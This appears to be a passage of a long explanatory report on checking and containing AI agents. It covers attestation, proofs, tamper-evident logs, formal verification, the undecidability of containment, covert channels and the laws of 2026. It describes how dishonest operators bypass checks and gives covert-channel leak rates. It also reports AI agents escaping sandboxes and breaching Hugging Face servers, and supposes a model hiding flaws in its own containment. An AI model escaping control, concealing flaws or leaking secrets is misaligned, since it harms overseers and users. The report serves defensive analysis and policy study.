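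The difficulty is in generating the proof. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that proving one run of a model with 13 billion learned numbers took just under 15 minutes, roughly 9,000 times as long as the tenth of a second an attestation takes. Bicakci, writing in April 2026, still considers such proofs too expensive for routine use with models of tens of billions of learned numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption, which would let a company run the model on a request it can't read, is even further from routine use.

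Proofs that took less computation would solve only part of the problem. They would catch a company that charged for a large model and secretly answered with a small one. But if a forged hotel email fooled the model, the proof would still be valid, because the model did produce that output.

### Tamper-evident logs and receipts

Attestation and cryptographic proofs concern a single moment, whereas an owner in a dispute needs evidence of what happened last month. A tamper-evident log provides it by chaining its entries together. If eᵢ is the latest entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of everything before it, the new fingerprint is

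hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. The company could still rewrite the whole chain, so someone outside the company has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. The people who keep copies also have to compare them, or the company could show each of them a different log. Airlock's outside ledger serves this purpose. Such a log can't reveal an event that the company never entered.

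Bicakci proposes a signed record for each grant application that an AI helps to score. It contains fingerprints of the applicant's file, the cleaned-up text the model read, and the model and scoring rules, along with the time and result. An appeals board could use it to check whether the agency had switched models or changed a score. A travel company could issue a similar receipt with each booking, and the owner would need to look at it only if something went wrong.

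Some systems use signed records to protect against hijackers, but not against operators. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system built for supercomputers that signs evidence of each agent's file access, network use and tool calls. Software then compares this evidence with rules for the agent's task. The rules alone detected 75% of the test attacks, and adding known patterns of past attacks raised this to 100%. But the design assumes that whoever runs the computers is honest, since that person also controls the software that checks the evidence.

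### Independent audits

An auditor can assess things a fingerprint can't show, such as whether a guardrail that misses 46% of unsafe content is good enough. But an ordinary audit covers only the system the auditor saw, and the company could install a different one the next day.

In an attestable audit, the auditor's tests run inside a trusted execution environment, and the signed result identifies the exact model tested. If the public service later attests that it is running the same model, the user knows that the results still apply. They stop applying when the company changes the model, so frequent updates require frequent new audits. Proof-of-Guardrail lets developers change their agents freely as long as the guardrail stays the same, but it gives users no test results for the agent itself.

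### Formal verification and its price

Formal verification goes further than testing by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. No method can do this for every possible program, but it can work for a particular one, such as the code that enforces the $200 cap.

Formal verification used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anderson's 1972 requirement that a security check be small enough to analyse completely was therefore practical only for very small programs.

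AI has reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the work.

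Nobody has to read all 180 million lines of the proof, since a small program called a proof checker verifies every step and rejects an invalid proof, whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes language models ideal for writing proofs, because the checker catches any mistakes they make.

The comparison with seL4 makes Claude's work look somewhat stronger than it is, because seL4's proof established that the kernel does what its specification describes, while most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash. The libraries came with small test programs, each of which feeds data into one part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each no-crash proof covers one test program and establishes that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without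 a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

This holds for a program that does one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. The proof doesn't show that the program's output is right, and it doesn't cover the rest of the library or faults in a real chip or Linux kernel. Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is a far more common design.

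Even this narrow guarantee would help the travel assistant's owner. A program that opens hotel brochures handles files from strangers, and memory errors are a common way for a malicious file to take over such a program.

### Bugs outside the proof

A compression library called lean-zip shows how well a proof can hold up, and where it stops. Its developers proved that

decompress(compress(d)) = d

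for any data d smaller than a gigabyte. The programming blog kirancodes.me describes how a Claude agent then ran the library more than 105 million times in search of flaws. It found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover, as jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that the program needs in order to work. The formula above also leaves out files that the library's own compressor didn't make, and those are the files an attacker would send.

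A specification can be wrong too. For the $200 cap, it should require that the payments in any month satisfy

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ 200.

If the programmer writes aᵢ ≤ 200 for each payment instead, Claude may well find a flawless proof, but nothing limits the total. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the right specification is now the bottleneck. They still credit the method with finding bugs. In their example, an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's software for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes.

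A proof protects a user only if the company runs the program the proof covers. Proofs about compiled code make this easier to check, because attestation also measures compiled code. The user's phone can compare the attested fingerprint with the published fingerprint of the proved file. With a proof about source code, the user also has to trust the compiler.

### What a dishonest operator can still do

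A company that wants to cheat can run a genuine but feeble guardrail, attack its own hardware, or send traffic around the part that users can check. The methods differ in which of these they catch:

| Method | Feeble guardrail | Physical attack on the chip | Traffic sent around the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Not caught | Not caught, because the company can forge the signature | Caught only if the reply or the encryption is tied to the attested machine |
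| Cryptographic proof of output | Not caught | Caught, because no chip is involved | Caught if the user rejects answers without a proof |
| Tamper-evident log | Visible later, if the log includes the harmful actions | Old entries survive, but new ones may be false | Not caught unless someone notices missing entries |
| Independent audit | Caught, if the tests are good | Caught only by inspecting the premises | Caught only if the auditor can see all the traffic |
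| Formal verification | Caught only if the specification forbids the harm | Not caught, because the proof assumes a working chip | Not caught |

Physical attacks have become cheap. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment would cost around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using second-hand parts costing under $1,000. With physical access to a fully updated Intel server, the researchers extracted the key behind its attestations, which let them sign false statements about any software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection, and AMD's latest server chips were vulnerable to a related attack. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting the properties of large AI models, also excludes them.

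Current chips can't be repaired with a software update, so the practical defence is to know who has the machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation that manages a server sign a certificate for its processor's unique number. The user's device checks that this number matches the one in the attestation, which adds about 5 milliseconds. Someone who attests from a machine at home would fail this check, because no reputable data centre has signed a certificate for that processor.

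Whether this helps depends on who owns the data centre. If the travel company rents its server from a large cloud provider, its staff can't get at the hardware, so the certificate gives the user some assurance. If the company owns the data centre, it is vouching for itself. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so the user still has to trust the operator.

Traffic sent around the check is harder to rule out, because attestation shows what one machine is doing but can't show that no other machine is handling requests. A company could display an attested server and answer from an ordinary one. Signing the reply, as Proof-of-Guardrail does, exposes this substitution, as does Apple's method of encrypting requests for attested servers only. But if the owner types into the travel company's own app, the app can copy the request before encrypting it. And if the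 company also keeps the owner's airline password on an ordinary server, another program can book flights with it without the bookings appearing in the attested assistant's records. A safer design would have the owner's phone encrypt the password for the attested program alone, so that no other program ever holds it.

### Who can check on a user's behalf

These checks work only if someone runs them, and Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on other people's judgement of which guardrails are good. But not everyone has to check. If 1% of users' devices check at random and the company cheats 500 people, the chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, but if it cheats only one person, the chance is 1%. So it matters that Apple's system makes individuals hard to single out.

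Routine checks are probably best done by software on the user's own device, made by a company other than the one that runs the AI service. A phone or browser could refuse to connect to a server whose fingerprint isn't on an approved list. A competent organisation, such as a security laboratory, a consumer organisation or a regulator with legal powers to inspect, would have to test each version, read its specification and publish the fingerprints of those that passed. The user would then be trusting the list's publisher instead of the travel company, which is an improvement if the travel company doesn't fund the list.

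The owner can check some limits without cryptography because someone other than the operator enforces them. For example, the owner can try to buy a $201 ticket using a card with a $200 cap and see whether the bank declines the purchase.

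## Whether containment can be guaranteed

A guarantee of containment would have to cover everything an AI system might ever attempt. When a bank declines a $201 purchase on a card with a $200 cap, that shows only that the cap worked once. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that nobody can give such a guarantee for a sufficiently powerful AI. The paper was first released in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021, and its argument builds on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

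### From the halting problem to harm

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers stops, while one that keeps counting upwards doesn't. Turing proved that no program can tell the two kinds apart in every case. Computer scientists call this the undecidability of the halting problem.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adapts Turing's reasoning to AI. Suppose a checker correctly labels every AI model safe or unsafe. An opponent could write a model that runs a copy of the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the answer is "safe" and behaves perfectly if the answer is "unsafe". The checker would mislabel this model either way, so no such checker can exist.

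Alfonseca and colleagues reach the same conclusion directly from Turing's theorem. Let Harm(R, D) be a checker that always answers, and answers correctly, whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something harmful.

HaltHarm gets to step 2 only if step 1 finishes, so

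Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = yes if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with the harm checker could therefore use it to decide whether any given program halts. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the harm checker cannot exist.

For example, suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stops when it finds one, and step 2 deletes the owner's photographs. To predict whether the photographs are safe, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, which holds that no such number exists. It would also have to settle every other question that a programmer can turn into a search.

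Alfonseca and colleagues move from programs to superintelligence by assuming that such an AI can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Under these definitions, no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

### What the theorem leaves possible

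The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. A checker can't do all three of these things for every program: give an answer, never pass a harmful program, and never refuse a harmless one. Engineers can give up the last requirement and refuse any program they can't prove safe. The 2021 version of the paper includes a concession, absent from the 2016 version, that approximate checks are possible with an error rate that is small but never zero. That concession is still too pessimistic in one respect, because a cautious checker can make all its errors by refusing harmless programs.

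The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, makes this point with an analogy: no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard the problem is, and later work on these programs has also shown the difficulty. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved, so nobody knew whether the best one found so far was the busy beaver for that size. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question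 with a computer-checked proof.

CSER also replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That would suit the travel assistant, which only needs to call a few booking services, but not a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs.

The better reply for coding agents is that most containment doesn't require prediction. A bank can enforce a spending cap without predicting what an assistant will try to buy. If the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has no permission to delete photographs, it can't delete them, whether or not the conjecture is true. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca extended the claim to AI of human ability by asking whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Probably nobody can, but a bank can keep a clerk out of the vault without predicting what the clerk will do.

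The proof relies on one kind of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's theorem, has no contact with the outside world. Their result concerns predicting what a program will do once it can act, and does not settle whether a sealed computer can stay sealed.

Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes a containment algorithm unusable, because people couldn't tell whether it was still analysing the AI or had stopped. A deadline solves that problem, because people can refuse to run any program the checker hasn't approved by then.

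### What each guarantee costs

All of these guarantees have a price, because they refuse some things that would have been harmless and useful:

| Guarantee | What it refuses unnecessarily |
|---|---|
| Run one program that someone has proved safe | Every other safe program, including the next version of this one |
| Run anything that a checker can prove safe | Safe programs whose proofs are too hard to find |
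| Stop every program after a fixed time | Safe tasks that take longer |
| Allow only listed actions | Useful actions that nobody thought to list |
| Replace any output that a judge rejects | Good answers that the judge gets wrong |

Melo and colleagues favour building systems from parts already proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve the proof. This method produces infinitely many safe systems, but it excludes nearly all of today's large models, because training sets their parameters without any such proof.

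A time limit makes more questions answerable. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, so each step always ends. But an agent runs the model in a loop, which may never end unless something outside it counts the steps and stops it. With a limit, someone could in principle test every possible input. In practice, there are too many inputs to test. A 1,000-character email contains 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible emails of that length. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a practical maximum, enough to test every ten-character message. A time limit also does little by itself to prevent harm, since an agent can delete a folder of photographs in under a second.

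Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence would lose too much of its usefulness under these restrictions. They doubt that a system restricted enough to verify could help with the problems people would want it for, such as epidemics and poverty. This is a better argument than the theorem. Even on ordinary tasks, strict rules can make a system less useful, as Microsoft's tests of information-flow rules showed. But developers can often verify the barrier instead of the AI. A proof about the program that enforces a spending cap doesn't have to describe the model, so it remains valid when developers switch to a more capable model.

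### Defining harm

The proof treats "harm people" as a command that a program either runs or doesn't. Real harm depends on circumstances the program may not have access to. A $150 hotel deposit is harmless to most travellers but hurts someone whose rent is due tomorrow. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks every output and replaces a bad one with a harmless dummy. They admit the main difficulty is writing the function that judges which outputs are bad.

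Engineers usually avoid the problem by choosing a rule that a computer can check, such as "spend no more than $200 a month". This cap would block a payment the owner may want to make, like $250 for a ticket to a funeral, and allow a harmful one, like $20 to a blackmailer. Proving that the cap is always enforced doesn't make it match what the owner cares about any better.

Literal obedience isn't a good substitute. Yampolskiy uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Braking immediately on a motorway would obey the order but endanger the passenger. To wait for a safe place, the car has to judge what the passenger meant, so the passenger relies on its judgement as well as on a technical limit.

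### Covert channels and physical leaks

A proof about software covers only what its mathematical model of the computer describes. Most models describe memory and files but leave out how long each step takes, how much power it uses and how warm the chip gets. A program can send information by varying any of these, so a proof that it never writes to a forbidden file doesn't show that it sends nothing out.

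Suppose a contained program can make the processor busy or idle 100 times a second, and a program outside can notice the difference. Each change carries one bit, so a 1,000-byte key takes 8,000 ÷ 100 = 80 seconds to leak. Other activity on the machine interferes with the signal, but this only slows the leak. If a fraction p of the bits arrive wrong, the most that each one can carry is

C = 1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

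If one bit in ten is wrong, C is 0.53 and the key takes about two and a half minutes to send. Deliberately adding noise is therefore a weak defence unless the noise is heavy.

The same channel would need about 2,500 years to leak a one-terabyte file of model weights, so covert channels mainly threaten small secrets such as passwords and keys. In 1985, the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computers treated a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second as fast, and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Even at 1 bit per second, the key would leak in just over two hours, but a key that expires after an hour would stop working before all of it had leaked.

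Airlock, the design that runs an agent and its supervisor in separate protected machines, removes many but not all of these channels. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that the agent's machine still has to exchange a few values with the host when it looks up which devices it has. If the host colludes with the agent, the agent could hide data in those values or in their timing. It could also send signals by competing for shared parts of the processor.

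All these channels need a receiver, and a user can remove most of the possible receivers by giving the agent its own computer with no other untrusted software on it. This is expensive for a cloud company, which makes its money by sharing each machine among many customers.

Physical effects can also break a barrier rather than leak information through it. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that programs could alter data they had no permission to change by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of a memory chip. The operating system's code was correct, but its designers had assumed that memory keeps what a program stores there, which wasn't true of some chips. Chip makers can fix a known fault of this kind, but a proof about software can't show that the hardware has no others.

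### Whether containment should come before alignment

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind, argues that containment has to come before alignment. In a January 2026 post on X, quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO*, he wrote that without containment, "alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely". The argument is that developers will make mistakes when they try to give a system good goals, and they can correct those mistakes only if the system can't do serious damage or prevent the correction.

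Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, writes that no developer, researcher or policy expert he has met can explain convincingly how to guarantee safety. He writes that every laboratory and government would have to contain and align a system that keeps improving "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He proposes building systems with limited autonomy for particular fields, such as medicine. He also told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. That promise is hard to test from outside, and not all of Microsoft's competitors have made it.

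Suleyman (2023) also uses "containment" more broadly than security engineers do. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* describes containment as a set of guardrails rather than a magic box, and includes social and legal mechanisms as well as technical ones.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure, because people eventually have to get a system's goals right unless they intend to keep it locked up forever. A completely isolated AI is safe but useless, and every channel that makes it useful also gives it some influence. If people act on its advice about medicine or the economy, its goals matter even if containment never fails.

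Suleyman and Bostrom disagree less than their slogans suggest, because containment can come first in time and still be insufficient in the long run. For today's agents, putting containment first, as Suleyman does, is the better guide, since an outsider can hijack an agent even if its goals are good. Bostrom's point matters more as people give AI systems more decisions and check fewer of them.

Yampolskiy doubts that either approach can fully succeed. He accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program can be verified and controlled, but thinks safety research should be judged on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He expects people to face that case eventually and to get only one chance at it. He thinks they can achieve "safer AI" at most, which he considers inadequate when human survival is at stake. Vinge had earlier asked readers to imagine being locked up while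 thinking a million times faster than their captors. In one day, such a prisoner would have the equivalent of over 2,700 years to plan.

Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, but that doesn't show it is unsolvable. He quotes Yudkowsky's useful distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility and "I can't see any way to do that." The undecidability theorem is a mathematical proof about a narrower question, while Vinge's thought experiment is of the second kind. Extra thinking time helps a prisoner find a flaw in the walls or a persuasive argument, but it doesn't create a network connection without the hardware for one. Yampolskiy's standard is also wrong for the owner of a travel assistant, who gains a lot from a cap that prevents most of the possible losses.

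Security engineers are the most optimistic. Designs such as Airlock assume that a hostile agent will take over its whole machine, and rely on a narrow boundary around that machine. On this view, containment depends on how much code the agent can attack, and engineers can keep reducing that code, testing it and proving parts of it correct. *When the Agent Is the Adversary* goes further and calls such containment the only durable strategy, because equally capable models will spread to people who don't align them. Its author holds patents on related technology, which is a reason for some caution. The argument also has a gap, because a strong barrier around one's own agent doesn't contain a model that someone else has downloaded.

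The 2026 incidents partly support the engineers' view. Most of the test environments failed because someone had left a connection open, which a careful check would have found. OpenAI's agents are a harder case, because they got out again through a new flaw two days after the company repaired the ones it knew about.

### Whether better models help attackers or defenders

Engineers can keep pace only if they find and repair flaws before an AI exploits them. Suleyman suggests asking whether a technology favours offence, as the V-2 missile did, or defence, as radar did. AI that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

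The evidence of growing danger is strong. In SandboxEscapeBench, the test of container escapes, newer models solved tasks that every earlier model had failed. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI can no longer rule out that one of its models has "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's own framework. However, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs while writing proofs about open-source software.

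Attackers need only one flaw, and they don't have to wait for anyone to install anything. An analysis of financial risk on DebateUS argues that this gives them the advantage, because they can exploit a flaw faster than defenders can repair it, and many banks use the same software. But defenders can search for flaws first. They have the source code and can remove features they don't need, and one repair protects everyone who installs it.

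A simple model shows how these advantages combine. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender use equally good tools, so each has the same chance q of finding any given flaw. The defender searches first and repairs everything it finds. A flaw is then useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it and the attacker finds it, which has probability (1 − q)·q. The chance that the attacker gets in is

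1 − (1 − q(1 − q))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in if the defender repairs first | Attacker gets in if nobody repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |

As tools improve, a diligent defender becomes less safe at first and then much safer, while an owner who never installs updates only becomes less safe. In the model, the two sides are assumed to find flaws independently. If they use similar AI models, they will probably miss the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. A larger budget, on the other hand, improves the attacker's odds.

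Containing a new AI model is a special case because the model may be better at finding flaws than any tool its developers had when they built the barriers. If the developers' tools find 90% of flaws, the developers fix those, and the model independently finds 99%, then the model has a 65% chance of getting through a barrier that started with ten flaws. If the barrier started with one flaw, the chance falls to 10%. Small, simple barriers therefore become more valuable as models improve, which supports Anderson's old requirement that a security check be small enough to analyse completely.

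Developers could ask the new model to look for flaws in its own containment, but it might leave one out in order to exploit it. They can avoid relying on the model's honesty by asking for a machine-checked proof instead of a list of bugs, though the proof would cover only the software.

Developers also hope to catch escape attempts as they happen, but the UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is getting more difficult. Developers who can't count on noticing an attempt have to rely more on barriers that work without monitoring, and on keeping valuable credentials and data out of the system's reach.

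## What the law requires of developers and what users can claim

When a barrier fails, the law determines who has to report the failure and who pays for the damage. AI developers owe most of their newer legal duties to governments. A person who has lost money or had an account misused usually has to rely on older laws about hacking, payments and consumer protection.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

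The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, and the European Commission says the ban covers every AI system, whenever it came onto the market. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
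3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
4. The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. *Article 5* of the Act covers harm to the person whose behaviour changed and to "another person or group of persons".

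Everyday manipulation will often not meet the fourth condition. If the travel assistant falsely reports that the cheap fare has sold out and its owner pays $80 more, the assistant has deceived the owner and changed their decision, but $80 is hardly significant harm. The ban is more likely to apply if a companion app uses guilt to push a vulnerable person into ruinous spending.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, enforces the ban for assistants whose provider also made the underlying model. If a travel company builds its assistant on another company's model, a national authority is usually responsible.

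### EU duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must test them and reduce the risks, which include loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers must also adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

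Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their 2026 incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One topic of the requests was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

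Formal investigations may come next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the research exemption covers testing

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think they are outside the Commission's authority. A recital in the Act, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exclusion to research aimed at a product.

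*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo written at the evaluation company Apollo Research before the incidents, gives arguments for and against applying the Act to AI systems used only inside the company that developed them. One argument for applying it is that the duty to reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including development before release, if the model is covered by the Act. Another is that a company may put a system into service by letting its own staff use it, in which case the exclusion for research and development would no longer apply.

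A separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which counts research as scientific only if it is small in scale and done under controlled conditions. On that reading, a test in which agents ran code on 41 of another company's production servers would be hard to defend as scientific research. But the comparison may not hold, since some purely scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are very large.

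The Act's testing exclusion also does not cover tests "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test on the live internet counts as such a test. That argument is weaker for an escape than for a test with deliberate internet access, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

An exclusion for unreleased models could affect the two models in the Hugging Face attack differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, so the exclusion is hard to apply to it. The other was an internal research model, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that it was the main driver of the intrusion. If the exclusion covers that model, the law may regulate the most dangerous tests the least.

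### California's SB 53 and federal policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids this dispute by explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and Pistillo quotes the requirement to manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer is large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

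SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the Hugging Face attack. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives injured people no right to sue for a breach of these safety duties.

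A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes how export controls barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every customer until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

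### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is also considering a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow or shut down a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored it, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

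The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models whose training computation would cost over $100 million. They would have 15 days to report any of these events:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
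- concealment of the system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

Only the second event requires a minimum amount of harm. However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency powers, even though the sponsors cited that attack as a reason for the bill. The exclusion probably covers an agent that escapes during a test, because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", although it does define red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which an escaped agent has left.

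Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations involving a shutdown order. They would have to notify users of such an order where practicable, but would have to report the incident itself only to the government.

### State investigations and lawsuits

State attorneys general were looking into OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition had demanded documents in June about matters including minors, health data and flattery by OpenAI's models.

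Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records after the attack. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and California later issued one too. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware also issued one, a year after approving the company's restructuring. California sued on 16 November. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

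A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. LASST also cites a 2026 state law, Civil Code section 1714.46, which stops a defendant from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants the court to prevent a repeat. A win therefore wouldn't necessarily bring money to the people whose accounts the agents used.

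### Evidence or the developer's word

The rules differ in how much a developer has to demonstrate:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Documented tests of the model, which the Commission can check with its own evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published framework, with penalties for materially false statements about following it |
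| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, but participation is voluntary | Nothing, unless the developer gives the government access |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | The ability to shut the model down, which officials verify after an order |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Undecided |

Article 55 comes closest to requiring evidence, but testing a model's abilities doesn't show that its sandbox works. Providers can also use an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance, so a good deal still depends on documents they write themselves. SB 53 relies mostly on developers' own statements, with penalties for false ones. None of these rules requires remote attestation or gives users a right to inspect the evidence.

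The Manchester Compact could lead to more outside checks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now British users cannot enforce anything under the compact.

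### A manipulated user

No rule in the table requires a company to tell users that its AI manipulated them. Since August 2026, the EU has required providers to make it clear that people are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, but this disclosure doesn't reveal a hidden commission. A user can complain to a national authority under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't provide compensation.

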